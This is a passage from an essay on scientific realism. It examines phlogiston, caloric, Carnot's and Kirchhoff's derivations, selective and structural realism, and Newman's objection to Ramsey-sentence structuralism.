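Phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's oxygen theory both treat burning, breathing and the formation of a calx as the same kind of process, and smelting as its reverse. None of this is obvious from how the processes look. Chemists can also use Lavoisier's terms to reinterpret the phlogistonists' tables of affinity, which recorded how readily substances combine. The pattern led to a discovery in the early 1780s, when Joseph Priestley, who took inflammable air to be phlogiston, heated a calx of lead in it and obtained metallic lead as the gas disappeared.

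Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, concludes that the phlogiston theory correctly described some of the causal structure of the world, and that some of its central terms can count as referring. Putnam had refused to extend his charitable rule to phlogiston. The two views are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the substance from the process of losing it. There is no single substance that all burning bodies give off, but the phlogistonists' word for losing phlogiston refers to a real kind of reaction.

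The pattern that survived is also quite limited. It sorts reactions into two opposite kinds and gives a rough order of how readily substances undergo them, but it gives no correct account of weight. A metal gains weight when it becomes a calx, which is hard to explain if it has only lost something. Lavoisier's success with weights was one of the main reasons for accepting oxygen.

### What Schurz proved

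Laudan had argued that the successful examples of correspondence come mainly from mechanics, with no reason to expect them elsewhere. Schurz's *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence* presents a theorem that gives a reason. An example makes its assumptions easier to follow. Zinc and iron form a calx when heated in air, and they dissolve in hydrochloric acid, giving off an inflammable gas. Gold does neither. A phlogistonist explains both reactions by saying that zinc and iron are rich in phlogiston. (Copper forms a calx but doesn't dissolve in this acid, so a fuller account would need degrees of richness.) Schurz assumes the following.

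1. The old and new theories share a vocabulary for describing observations, and both apply to at least two kinds of circumstances, such as heating in air and contact with acid.
2. The old theory has a theoretical term that goes with a particular result in each kind of circumstance. A metal heated in air forms a calx if and only if it is rich in phlogiston, and the same holds for dissolving in acid. The result of one test therefore predicts the result of the other.
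3. The new theory makes the same predictions from one test to the other, and makes them by way of some theoretical description of the metal.
4. Neither theory implies, from a description of the metal alone, whether anyone will heat it or put it in acid.

By the theorem, the new theory must then contain an expression that matches the old term in all of these circumstances. For "rich in phlogiston", Schurz identifies the match as electropositivity, the tendency of a substance's atoms to give up electrons. Losing phlogiston matches giving up electrons to another substance. He finds no such match for "phlogiston" itself, because phlogiston theory never tied that word closely enough to particular results. Schurz also applies the theorem to classical and relativistic mass.

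Much of the proof depends on the fourth assumption, although it looks trivial. By the third, the new theory has a description that goes with a positive result in each test, and another that goes with a negative result. Suppose that both descriptions could be true of the same metal. In acid, the metal would then have to both dissolve and not dissolve, so the theory would imply that nobody ever puts it in acid, which the fourth assumption rules out. The same reasoning shows that every metal must fit at least one of the descriptions. Each description is therefore true exactly when the other is false, so the positive one does everything that "rich in phlogiston" did.

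The proof uses only the old theory's statements about tests, so the two theories can contradict each other about everything else. The second assumption excludes theories with a separate cause invented for each effect. Schurz's example is Aristotle's physics, in which each kind of motion had its own cause and no single term linked different kinds of observation, so the proof doesn't establish a correspondence between it and Newton's physics.

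This answers Laudan, because it shows that correspondence can arise wherever a single theoretical term connects different kinds of observation. But if a new theory that keeps the old predictions in this way must contain a matching expression, finding the match adds little further evidence that either theory is true. The theorem also doesn't require the matching expression to name anything natural or simple, as "electropositive" does. It might be a long list of conditions that happen to go together. Schurz says that the old term refers indirectly to what the new expression describes only if the new expression refers to something. To get from success to partial truth, he adds an assumption he calls minimal realism, which an antirealist can reject while accepting the entire theorem.

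### Structure that disappeared

Scientists have also abandoned structures. Kyle Stanford offered as an example Weismann's claim that different cells receive different parts of the hereditary material. Votsis replies that this claim made no successful predictions. He says that structural realists need to defend only "operative" structures, meaning those responsible for a theory's success.

Descartes's followers held that the planets float in a whirlpool of fluid round the Sun, which explained why they all travel in the same direction and in nearly the same plane. Newton's laws allow orbits in any direction, so his successors lost this explanation. Votsis says it was never well confirmed, since no one detected the fluid and Halley's comet orbits in the opposite direction. Astronomers now explain the planets' common direction by a spinning disc of gas and dust from which they formed, and have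 photographed such discs round young stars. This restores something like the Cartesian pattern, but places the rotation in the past. Similarly, the idea that heat is a kind of motion goes back to antiquity, but scientists made little use of it for long periods before the nineteenth century. A true claim can evidently drop out of science for a time, so the loss of a structure does not show that it was false.

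Radder's best example is Poiseuille's law, which relates the flow of a liquid through a narrow tube to the tube's dimensions and the pressure. A tube twice as wide carries 16 times as much liquid. Radder says the law cannot be derived from the quantum theory of fluids. Votsis answers that nobody has given it up, and doctors still use it to calculate blood flow. He therefore revises his claim so that a structure may also survive alongside the new theories, without following from any of them.

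His claim is now that approximately all operative structures survive, whether unchanged, through a smooth limit, through a partly discontinuous limit, or separately from current theories. Allowing these forms of survival makes the claim harder to refute from the historical record, but an operative structure that vanished altogether would still count against it.

The Titius–Bode law of planetary distances may be a case of mathematical structure that succeeded but did not survive. The law fit Uranus, and it also gave a distance of 2.8 times the Earth's distance from the Sun for the gap between Mars and Jupiter, where Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres in 1801 at 2.77 times. But it failed for Neptune, and no accepted theory implies it. Ordinary realists can set the case aside because the law posits nothing unobservable, but structural realists can't use that reply, since the law is purely structural.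 They can still reply that the two successes were luck, or that an isolated rule is not a mature theory. Both replies are reasonable here, though an antirealist could ask why other successes can't be explained by luck too.

### Choosing the structure afterwards

Van Fraassen finds it embarrassing to claim that science preserves structure and then to identify the structure "by noticing what has been preserved". If "structure" means whatever survives, then structure survives by definition, and the history of science cannot be evidence for or against the claim. Stemeroff worries similarly that realists who read an old theory through modern mathematics may impose continuity on the historical record instead of finding it there.

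Several of the cases above partly support this charge. Physicists found the part of Newton's theory that general relativity preserves by rewriting Newton's theory in Einstein's style. Votsis's distinction between partial and complete discontinuity depends on which features count as essential, and a defender of Newton in 1900 would surely have counted absolute simultaneity as essential. Only people who already knew about electrons could see the match between phlogiston and electrons.

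The charge is weaker where a realist could have named the structure in advance. Before 1905, anyone could have identified the momentum formula and the inverse-square law as the equations behind Newton's successes, and both survived as limiting cases. Similarly, a structural realist today can predict that whatever replaces general relativity will give nearly the same equations for Mercury's orbit. This is a safe prediction, and van Fraassen would make it too, because he expects any new theory to keep the old one's successful predictions. To go further than he does, a structural realist would have to name, before the next theory is known, relations among unobservable things that will also survive. Votsis's notion of an operative structure could help find these relations, since historians can trace, without knowing what came later, which assumptions scientists used to derive a successful prediction.

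## Did the successful parts of abandoned theories describe real things?

Parts of an old theory other than its equations may have helped produce its successes. Selective realists believe whichever parts produced them, mathematical or not, and expect later theories to keep those parts. If they are right, Worrall gave up more of the old ontology than he needed to. Other realists had already tried to save the ontology more directly, by arguing that words like "ether" referred to something real all along.

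### What "ether" referred to

*In Defense of Convergent Realism* (1982), by Hardin and Rosenberg, offers realists two replies to Laudan. First, they argue that a theory can be approximately true even if its central terms do not refer. Nothing in modern genetics is quite like the gene of Mendel's theory, they say, yet biologists regard that theory as close to the truth. Second, they argue from their causal theory of reference that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field, since the field plays the causal role physicists had given the ether.

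In *Realism without the Real*, Laudan (1984) answered that both replies concede what realists wanted to defend. If Mendel's theory could succeed even though nothing like his genes exists, then the success of modern genetics is no evidence that the entities it posits exist. As for causal roles, Aristotle explained a stone's fall by its natural place, Descartes by a whirling fluid, and Newton by gravitational attraction. By Hardin and Rosenberg's rule, all three were referring to gravity, although a force acting across empty space was foreign to the physics of Aristotle and Descartes. Laudan says that Hardin and Rosenberg mistake a shared problem for a shared ontology. Worrall also thought that reference of this kind was too easy to achieve.

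Philip Kitcher, a realist, refined the proposal in 1993 by arguing that the same words can refer on some occasions and not on others. Joseph Priestley called oxygen "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies were thought to emit. He was referring to oxygen when he described how light and easy his breathing felt after inhaling the gas, but to nothing when he used the words to mean whatever is left once phlogiston has been removed, since phlogiston does not exist.

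Kitcher's account of how Priestley spoke is sensible, but Stanford (2003) objects in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* that it does not help realism. On this account, terms refer only when the speaker is not relying on the theory. If Priestley could refer to oxygen while being badly wrong about it, we may be referring to electrons while being just as wrong about them.

Psillos (1999), in *Scientific Realism: How Science Tracks Truth*, holds that a term from an abandoned theory refers only if something fits its core causal description, which consists of the properties a thing must have to play the role the theory gives it. Phlogiston had to leave a body when it burned. Nothing does this in the way the theory required, so "phlogiston" does not refer. The ether had to carry light waves and store their energy in transit. The electromagnetic field does both, so on this account "ether"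 refers to the field. The claims that the ether was made of molecules or was an elastic solid were not part of the core description.

Maxwell would have disagreed about which parts of his description of the ether were the core. He argued at the end of his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873) that energy which has left one body and not yet reached another must be somewhere, and that "there must be a medium or substance in which the energy exists". He did not mean a field that exists in its own right. Stanford concludes that if Maxwell could not tell which parts of his description the ether had to satisfy, we should not trust our own judgement about electrons. Psillos has a way of distinguishing "ether" from "phlogiston", but he applies it already knowing about the modern field.

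Whether a word from an abandoned theory refers to anything may matter less than philosophers have supposed. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, observes that scientists can keep a word through a radical change of theory, or drop one even though much of the theory survives. He asks what we would now say about caloric and the ether if physicists had kept those words. A realist can avoid the question by asking which claims about caloric or the ether were needed for a successful prediction.

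### A test for the working parts

Kitcher distinguished working posits, which scientists use in solving problems, from presuppositional posits, which seem to be needed only for the explanations to be true. He put the ether in the second group because physicists could remove it without losing any derivation. Psillos saw the obvious objection that we know the ether was removable only because physicists later removed it. He proposed a test based on the derivation itself. An assumption H makes an essential contribution to a prediction if it meets two conditions.

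1. The other assumptions do not yield the prediction without H.
2. No other available hypothesis that is consistent with those assumptions could take H's place.

A replacement must have some independent support and must not be invented for the purpose. Otherwise anyone could replace H with the statement that the prediction is true, and no assumption would ever be essential. Newton's claim that the centre of mass of the universe is at absolute rest is an idle assumption, because the calculated orbits are the same without it.

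Philosophers also call this view deployment realism, as Alai (2021) does in *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment*. It lets a realist deny the first step of Laudan's counterexample argument, that a theory can be approximately true only if its central terms refer. If the theory's predictions did not depend on a central term, the parts they did depend on can still be true.

### Laplace and the speed of sound

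Caloric is the best test of selective realism because it was supposed to be a substance and no such substance exists. In the late eighteenth century, many chemists and physicists took heat to be caloric, a fluid of fine particles that repel one another. They thought caloric could not be created or destroyed, and that it raised a body's temperature when it was free but not when it was latent.

Newton calculated that sound travels at √(P/ρ), where P is the pressure of the air and ρ its density. For air at 0 °C this gives about 280 metres per second, but the measured speed is about 331. Sound travels as a series of compressions, and its speed depends on how strongly the air resists them. Newton assumed the air stays at the same temperature, in which case squeezing it by 1 per cent raises its pressure by 1 per cent.

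Pierre-Simon Laplace realised that sound waves warm the air they compress, as a bicycle pump does. The vibrations are too fast for the heat to spread, and warm air pushes back harder. When the density rises by 1 per cent, the pressure therefore rises by γ per cent instead of 1 per cent, where γ is the heat needed to warm air by one degree at constant pressure divided by the heat needed at constant volume. This changes the formula for the speed of sound from √(P/ρ) to √(γP/ρ), where P is pressure and ρ is density. The modern value of γ is 1.4, which raises the calculated speed by a factor of 1.18, from 280 to 331 metres per second.

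Laplace's figure, published in 1816, was 345.18 metres per second. He had taken γ to be 1.5 from poor measurements by François Delaroche and Jacques Étienne Bérard. With 1.4, his calculation would have given about 333. Whether this was a novel prediction is debatable, since physicists had measured the speed of sound long before and Laplace wanted to explain why Newton's figure was too low. But his result was more than a fit to known data, because he took γ from experiments on heating gases and did not adjust it to match the speed of sound.

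Psillos argues that Laplace did not need heat to be a substance. The calculation requires that compression warms air, that the heat stays where it is during a vibration, and that γ has a certain value. All three are compatible with heat being either a fluid or a motion of particles, so by Psillos's test the fluid contributed nothing to the calculation's success. Modern physicists still accept all three.

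Hasok Chang (2003), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, replies that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes. According to lecture notes from the LSE, Laplace explained why air warms when it is compressed without added heat by saying that compression forces latent caloric into its free state. The modern explanation is that compression does work on the air and so gives it energy. Laplace also derived the pressure of a gas from the repulsion between molecules loaded with caloric, a derivation that relies heavily on the fluid's self-repulsion. In his 1821 argument, which lecture slides from NYU set out, the pressure is proportional to ρ²c², where c is the free caloric in each molecule.

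Both are right about different things. Caloric gave Laplace a reason to expect the warming, and it explained why gases press on their containers and expand when heated. But these were known facts, not novel predictions. The formula for the speed of sound depends only on the fact that compressed air gets warmer, which Laplace could have learned from experiment. Siméon Denis Poisson's 1823 law for such compressions raises a similar worry because he treated the heat in a gas as a definite quantity fixed by its pressure, volume and temperature. No such quantity exists, but he used it only to express how much heat a gas absorbs in a very small change, which is well defined in modern thermodynamics.

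### An assumption that Carnot did need

Sadi Carnot's theory of engines is a harder case for Psillos. In 1824 Carnot argued that the most work anyone can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures of the boiler and the condenser, not on whether the engine uses steam, air or anything else. The result survives in modern physics. In 1849 James Thomson used Carnot's theory to make a novel prediction, that pressure lowers the freezing point of water, and his brother William, later Lord Kelvin, confirmed it by experiment.

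Carnot believed that caloric produces work by passing from hot to cold, with none of it used up. In fact, an engine turns some of the heat into work. Psillos argues that Carnot was careful not to rely on the mistake. For the last stage of the engine's cycle, Carnot said only that the gas is compressed until it reaches the boiler's temperature. Émile Clapeyron, restating the theory ten years later, added the requirement that the gas give up exactly as much heat as it had taken in. Carnot also expressed doubts about the conservation of heat, though he wrote in the same work that to deny it "would be to overthrow the whole theory of heat".

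Carnot described the cycle carefully, but his proof that no engine can do better assumes that heat is never used up. Suppose his engine takes 100 units of heat from the boiler and does 25 units of work, while a rival does 30 with the same heat. The rival could then drive Carnot's engine backwards, returning 100 units of heat to the boiler. If heat is never used up, the boiler and the condenser end up as they started, and 5 units of work have come from nowhere, which Carnot rejected as perpetual motion. But if engines convert heat into work, the rival delivers 70 units to the condenser and the reversed engine takes out 75. The extra work comes from the condenser's heat, so energy is conserved. To rule out such a rival, Rudolf Clausius had to introduce a new principle in 1850, that heat does not pass by itself from a cold body to a hot one.

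The conservation of heat is false, but it seems to pass Psillos's test as a working assumption. Carnot's other premises do not yield his theorem without it, and in 1824 nobody had stated the principle that could replace it. A selective realist can correctly reply that the theorem needed only *some* premise that rules out a more efficient engine, and that Clausius found the true one. But Carnot could not have known which of his premises Clausius's would replace.

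### Is the choice made by looking back?

Stanford argues that selective realists identify the working parts of past theories by checking which parts we still accept, a general charge that resembles van Fraassen's complaint about structure. Psillos answers that scientists themselves routinely separate working parts from idle ones, without waiting for the next theory. Joseph Black, who introduced the idea of latent heat, told his students that neither the account of heat as a fluid nor the account of heat as the motion of particles had yet explained all the facts. Laplace and Antoine Lavoisier declined to choose between the two accounts and built their measurements of heat on what the two had in common.

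Philosophers quote conflicting passages from Lavoisier's textbook of chemistry on whether heat is caused by a real substance. Psillos quotes his statement that "we are not obliged to suppose this to be a real substance", while Stanford quotes his statement that it is difficult to conceive of the effects of heat without "a real, material substance". In *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, Cañas (2025) argues that ordinary standards of historical accuracy can settle what Black and Lavoisier believed. Even so, other scientists were clearly wrong about which of their assumptions were indispensable. Maxwell thought the medium was indispensable, and Weismann wrote that "the conclusion is inevitable" that different cells receive different hereditary material.

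A better reply is to ignore what scientists said about their theories and inspect the derivations. In 1816 anyone could have seen that Laplace's formula contains no property of a fluid. In 1821 Fresnel pointed out that his diffraction formulas did not depend on which way the ether moves. Neither judgement required knowledge of later physics. Maxwell's remark about the medium expressed the limits of what he could conceive and was not a step in any calculation.

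This reply works only when someone can see how to do without an assumption. Psillos's second condition is met when no other hypothesis is *available*, so an assumption may count as essential merely because nobody has thought of an alternative. Carnot's use of the conservation of heat is an example. The test was meant to answer Stanford, but it is still open to his problem of unconceived alternatives. It is good at finding parts of a theory that its success did not depend on, which a realist can safely stop believing, but it is less reliable for showing that the remaining parts are all true.

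### Success from false assumptions

The hardest case for selective realists, where even hindsight does not help, is a formula that the German physicist Gustav Kirchhoff derived in 1882. It describes the light that reaches each point behind an opaque screen with a small hole in it. Saatsi and Vickers (2011), in *Miraculous Success?*, call the formula supremely accurate, and physicists still use it. The problem lies in what Kirchhoff assumed about the light itself, not in the ether, which the derivation does not need.

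- In the hole, the light wave is exactly as it would be if the screen were not there.
- Just behind the screen, the wave's amplitude is zero, and so is the rate at which the amplitude changes as one moves away from the screen.
- Light arriving from very far away on the dark side contributes nothing.

The second assumption is inconsistent with the existence of any light behind the screen. A wave that has zero amplitude and zero rate of change over even a small patch must be zero everywhere, including in the hole. Henri Poincaré noticed another sign of the inconsistency in 1892. Kirchhoff's formula does not reproduce the values Kirchhoff had assumed at the screen and the hole. Physicists later found consistent versions that drop one half of the second assumption, so Saatsi and Vickers think the more serious difficulty is that the assumed values are far from the true ones. The screen disturbs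 the light in the hole considerably, and there is light just behind the screen.

Kirchhoff's assumptions were working assumptions by any standard, but later physicists did not keep them as truths about light. Saatsi and Vickers conclude that "naïve optimism", the view that the truth of the working assumptions explains every novel success, is false. Structural realists face the same problem, because Kirchhoff's assumptions do not have the right structure either.

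Saatsi and Vickers think realism can still be defended if the case is unusual, and there is some reason to think it is. Kirchhoff's formula is accurate only when the hole is several wavelengths wide and the observer is several wavelengths away. It adds up contributions from the whole hole, and errors that vary rapidly from place to place tend to cancel at a distance, so the result can be accurate despite mistakes that would spoil other calculations. But Kirchhoff could not have known in 1882 that his formula succeeded in this way. Before taking a prediction's success as evidence that its assumptions are true, a selective realist therefore has to ask how sensitive the prediction is to errors in them, as well as whether it needed them.

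### Chakravartty's middle position

Where selective realism does well, the surviving parts look much like what a structural realist would keep. Laplace's formula, for example, relates the speed of sound to pressure, density and a ratio of specific heats. Votsis and Schurz (2011), in *A Frame Theoretic Analysis of Two Rival Conceptions of Heat*, compared the caloric theory with the kinetic theory that replaced it, and their findings favour structural realism. Vickers (2020), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, defends realism about Sommerfeld's formula for the hydrogen spectrum by arguing that enough of the relevant structure continued into the later theory.

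Structural realists also need to ask the selective realist's question of which parts of a theory produced its success. Stanford illustrates this with Francis Galton's law of ancestral inheritance, which says that a person's two parents together contribute half of the hereditary material, the four grandparents a quarter, the eight great-grandparents an eighth, and so on. The law still predicts averages for some traits in a freely breeding population. Yet geneticists do not think that inheritance has this structure, since everything a child inherits from a grandparent comes through a parent. Anyone who had taken the surviving equation to describe the structure of inheritance would therefore have been wrong.

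In *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism*, Chakravartty (2004) proposes combining the two views. He distinguishes abstract from concrete structure. A family tree and the draw for a knockout tournament can have the same abstract structure, because both branch repeatedly. A concrete structure also includes the kinds of properties that are related. For Chakravartty these are causal properties, such as mass and charge, which dispose a thing to behave in particular ways. Having a certain mass means, among other things, accelerating by a certain amount under a given force. So someone who knows how force, mass and acceleration are related knows something about a body's nature, and Worrall's distinction between structure and nature no longer holds.

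Chakravartty argues that realists should believe in a theory's detection properties, which are those with a known causal link to our instruments. The theory's other properties are auxiliary, and a realist should suspend judgement about them until someone detects them or rules them out. In practice, this means interpreting a theory's equations as describing as few properties as possible. Taken on their own, Fresnel's equations require intensities and directions of light, but neither an ether nor an electromagnetic field.

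The rule handles several earlier cases well. In the sound calculation, pressure, density and temperature are detection properties, while the caloric fluid is auxiliary. When Anderson photographed the track of a positron, he detected a particle's charge and had evidence about its mass, but the photograph gave no evidence about Dirac's invisible sea of electrons. A physicist in 1932 could have made that distinction without knowing that the sea would later disappear from physics, which partly answers Stanford. The rule also keeps terms from counting as referring to the same thing too easily. Oxygen has a fixed chemical composition, whereas various mixtures of gases could be free of phlogiston, so "dephlogisticated air" and "oxygen" do not name the same thing even though they share some causal roles.

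Chakravartty admits that this position requires scientists to suspend belief in the things that make their equations intelligible to them, as the ether did for Fresnel. The position may also concede too much to empiricism, since van Fraassen can already believe Fresnel's equations when they are read this way. It goes beyond empiricism only where instruments detect something the unaided senses cannot, such as the charge of an electron.

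David Papineau complained that structuralism of this sort does not restrict belief, because it has become ordinary realism. Chakravartty replies that ordinary realism has moved towards structuralism. He quotes Psillos, who writes that describing a thing's nature normally means giving its basic properties and the equations that govern its behaviour. On that account, the selective realist and Chakravartty believe the same things about the electron: it is a particle with a certain charge and mass that behaves in certain ways. Unlike Worrall, the selective realist can still believe that a particular kind of thing exists when a prediction depended on it. Worrall would accept the same equations but add that the nature of whatever satisfies them is unknown. He disagrees with the other two about whether a thing has any further nature to discover once we know how its charge and mass make it behave.

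## Can structure be known without knowing what has it?

Worrall claims to know the structure of light without knowing what light is. This makes sense only if one can describe a structure without describing the things that have it. Mathematicians define structure in a way that allows this. But a structure in their sense has so little to do with the things that have it that someone who knows it may know almost nothing about them.

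### Same structure, different things

In mathematics, a structure is a set of objects together with one or more relations between them. Frigg and Votsis (2011) explain in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism but were afraid to ask* that this definition treats the objects as featureless and a relation as a list of the objects it holds between. If Ann is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Carl, then the relation "taller than" is the list of ordered pairs (Ann, Ben), (Ben, Carl) and (Ann, Carl), which logicians call the relation's extension. The extension leaves out what "taller than" means, and expressions with different meanings can have the same extension. For instance, a list of the creatures with hearts is also a list of the creatures with kidneys, because every creature with one has the other.

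Two structures are isomorphic if their objects can be paired one to one so that a relation holds between objects in the first structure exactly when the corresponding relation holds between their partners in the second. Three books that cost £30, £20 and £10 form a structure with the relation "costs more than". If Ann is paired with the £30 book, Ben with the £20 book and Carl with the £10 book, each pair on the list for height becomes a pair on the list for price. The two structures are therefore isomorphic, although height has nothing to do with price. Rock, paper and scissors, with the relation "beats", also give a list of three pairs, but this structure is not isomorphic to the other two, because Ann is taller than both of the others and nothing in the game beats both of its rivals.

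An equation describes a structure of this kind if we ignore what its symbols stand for. A ball bouncing on a spring and the voltage across a capacitor can obey the same equation, although they are physically very different systems. In Chakravartty's terms, they share an abstract structure but not a concrete one.

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know nothing about the physical world except its abstract structure. He held that we have direct knowledge only of our perceptions, which are effects of physical things. If someone hears two different notes, different stimuli presumably reached her ear, and if the notes rise in pitch, their causes presumably form a series too. But the sound of a note gives her no reason to think its cause resembles it. This is a strong version of epistemic structural realism, the view that structure is all we can know. Russell applied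 it even to tables and chairs, while Worrall applies it only to unobservable things.

### A theory without its theoretical words

Worrall and his colleague Elie Zahar express the structure of a theory with a device the philosopher Frank Ramsey introduced in 1929. Grover Maxwell, who coined the name "structural realism" in 1968, had already used the device this way. The following toy theory shows how it works.

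1. A rock makes a Geiger counter click if and only if it contains an unstable atom.
2. A rock fogs a photographic plate if and only if it contains an unstable atom.

The first step is to separate the words for what people can observe ("rock", "click", "fog") from the rest. "Unstable atom" belongs with the rest, and so does "contains", since it relates rocks to things too small to see. The second step is to join the two statements into one and replace "unstable atom" with a variable X and "contains" with a variable R. The result is "a rock clicks if and only if it bears R to something that is X, and a rock fogs a plate if and only if it bears R to something that is X". This is neither true nor false, because X and R have no meaning yet. The last step is to put "there are a property X and a relation R such that" in front. In symbols, with r for rocks, a for unobservable things, C for clicking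 and F for fogging, the Ramsey sentence is

∃X ∃R ∀r [(Cr ↔ ∃a(Xa & Rra)) & (Fr ↔ ∃a(Xa & Rra))].

Like the original theory, the Ramsey sentence implies that the same rocks click and fog plates. It also implies that if any rock clicks, something unobservable exists. It leaves out only what the unobservable things are and how rocks are related to them. This seems to be just what Worrall needs, because physicists might keep the Ramsey sentence even if they one day gave up unstable atoms.

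### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman (1928) showed in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that we learn very little about things from being told only that some relation gives them a certain structure. For example, some relation orders the Moon, a teaspoon and Napoleon just as "taller than" orders Ann, Ben and Carl. Let R be the relation that holds between the Moon and the teaspoon, the teaspoon and Napoleon, and the Moon and Napoleon, in that order, and between no other pair. Pairing the Moon with Ann, the teaspoon with Ben and Napoleon with Carl shows that the two structures are isomorphic. Since a relation is only a list of pairs, R is as much a relation as "taller than". We could construct such a relation for any three things, so anyone who learns that some relation orders these three learns only how many there are.

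The same method of pairing off the objects and copying the relations across works for any structure and any collection of the right size. Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004), gives the example of time. A physicist might claim that the moments of time, ordered by "before", have the structure of the real numbers. The purely structural version of this claim is that some things, ordered by some relation, have that structure. This is true if there are at least as many things in the world as real numbers, whether or not any of them are moments of time.

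Russell replied to Newman in a letter of April 1928. On the usual reading, he accepted the objection and said he had never really meant that we know only structure, because he had assumed that perceptions are continuous in space and time with their causes. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the published letter is missing a "not" that would change how we understand Russell's view of the problem.

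In 1985 William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman applied Newman's objection to Ramsey sentences. To apply it to the toy theory, suppose that the rocks that click are exactly the ones that fog plates. Choose any unobservable thing, such as a particular air molecule in Paris. Let X be the property of being that molecule, and let R hold between each clicking rock and that molecule, and in no other case. A rock then bears R to something that is X exactly when it clicks, which is also exactly when it fogs a plate. The Ramsey sentence is therefore true, even if the rocks that click have nothing unusual inside them. Its truth requires only the observed pattern and at least one unobservable thing.

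Ketland proved that, in general, a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that matches the observable part of the world and contains the right number of unobservable objects. A model of a theory is a structure in which all of the theory's statements hold. To prove that such a model is enough, Ketland copied its relations onto the real unobservable objects, as in the example of the Moon and the teaspoon. Demopoulos and Friedman had thought that, given the right number of unobservable objects, the Ramsey sentence is true if the theory is consistent and has only true observational consequences. Ketland showed that a theory can meet both conditions without having a model that matches the observable world. According to Frigg and Votsis, this can happen only if the theory has an infinite model.

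The correction does little to help structural realists. Van Fraassen calls a theory empirically adequate if it has a model that matches the observable world, so someone who believes only the theory's Ramsey sentence believes what he does, plus a claim about how many unobservable things there are. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), a blog post, concludes that Ramsey-sentence structural realism is a form of anti-realism. That is fair, unless its defenders can rule out relations like the one with the molecule in Paris.

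### Keeping some of the words

Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, replies that critics who call Ramsey sentences trivial ignore the central role of observation. The toy theory's Ramsey sentence is not trivial, since a single rock that clicked without fogging a plate would make it false. But an empiricist also believes that every rock that clicks fogs a plate. The objection is that the Ramsey sentence implies almost nothing *beyond* what people can observe, so pointing to its observable consequences does not answer it.

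A better reply keeps more of the theory's words. *Ramseyfication and theoretical content* (2006), by Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi, argues that a structural realist may keep words like "part of", which apply to observable and unobservable things alike. We know what it is for a drawer to contain a spoon, and we can use the same word for a rock and an atom. If "contains" keeps its meaning in the toy theory, the molecule in Paris no longer makes the Ramsey sentence true, because no rock contains it. But the sentence is still true if X is the property of being part of a clicking rock, since every clicking rock contains parts with this property and no silent rock does.

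This reply restores a little ontology, since the sentence now implies that rocks which click have unobservable parts, but it still implies nothing about how those parts differ from the parts of a silent rock. *Ramsey equivalence* (2016) argues more generally that Newman's objection applies to exactly as much of a theory as one replaces with variables. Keeping some of the theory's terms therefore limits the objection, but avoiding it entirely requires keeping all of them, which means believing the original theory.

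### Adding laws

Melia and Saatsi recognised that keeping some words was not enough, so they proposed adding expressions such as "it is a law that". Scientific theories describe more than which things happen to go together. If the two statements about unstable atoms are laws, they also apply to rocks that might have existed but do not.

This rules out a property that is only a list. Suppose X meant being one of the parts of the rocks that actually click. A rock that never formed might have clicked if it had, but its parts wouldn't be on the list. "Being part of a clicking rock" is harder to exclude, because it applies to the parts of any rock that would click. If it is a law that the same rocks click and fog plates, the Ramsey sentence is true even with "it is a law that" in front of both halves. Adding laws therefore strengthens the theory's claim about clicking and fogging, which are observable,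 but adds no information about what distinguishes one rock's contents from another's.

Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that Melia and Saatsi's proposal effectively requires restricting which properties and relations X and R can stand for, a restriction they had rejected. The toy theory supports this, because excluding "part of a clicking rock" requires a further rule about which properties count.

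### Only natural relations

Newman had already considered such a rule, which would allow only "real" relations and exclude "fictitious" ones, whose only property is that they hold between the things they hold between. He showed that this excludes too little. Suppose we use the known structure of four events to name them a, α, β and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" then links a to each of the other three. It counts as real under the rule, but we learn nothing important about the events from it. To exclude it, we would need to separate important relations from trivial ones. But we know only which things these relations hold between, and Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as one of the basic qualities of the world.

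Other philosophers find the idea less absurd. David Lewis held that some properties are natural, which means roughly that things sharing them really are alike. If X has to be natural, being part of a clicking rock no longer qualifies. The Ramsey sentence then implies that clicking rocks all contain some real kind of thing that silent rocks lack, which would be false if different rocks clicked for unrelated reasons. This is the first reply to restore most of what the original theory claimed about the inside of a rock. But it does so by restoring ontology, because anyone who believes the sentence believes in a particular kind of unobservable thing that they cannot name. Frigg and Votsis add that ideas about which kinds are natural may change radically as science changes, so the pessimistic induction could apply to them too.

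Psillos objects that to know that some classes are natural is already to know something non-structural. *Ramsey equivalence* answers this well with the example of a mathematical group, which is a set with a rule for combining its members. All mathematicians know about an abstract group is its structure, which consists in certain lists being special, such as the list of triples in which the third member is the product of the first two. If no list were special, the set would have no structure to know except its size. So we can know that some relations are special without knowing what they are physically.

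The same paper finds a different fault in the restriction. Suppose one chemist says that some atoms are unstable, and another says that some atoms are not stable, meaning the same thing. The first chemist's Ramsey sentence requires a natural property that something has, while the second's requires a natural property that something lacks. If the world's only natural property belonged to everything, the first sentence would be true and the second false. Two ways of stating one theory would then differ in structural content. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to find the same structure in Fresnel's theory and Maxwell's, which use very different vocabularies. After considering repairs to the restriction, the paper cautiously concludes that the Ramsey sentence does not give a plausible account of structural content.

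Worrall has suggested another view of reference, in which a theory's mathematics may "globally reflect reality" even if its separate parts do not each refer to something. He gives few details, and Frigg and Votsis find it difficult to see how a whole structure could match the world unless some of its parts did.

### Is there a line between structure and nature?

Psillos's more basic objection to Worrall is that structure and nature form a continuum. He holds that describing a thing's nature normally means giving its basic properties and the equations it obeys. If he is right, a thing's nature is no less knowable than its structure.

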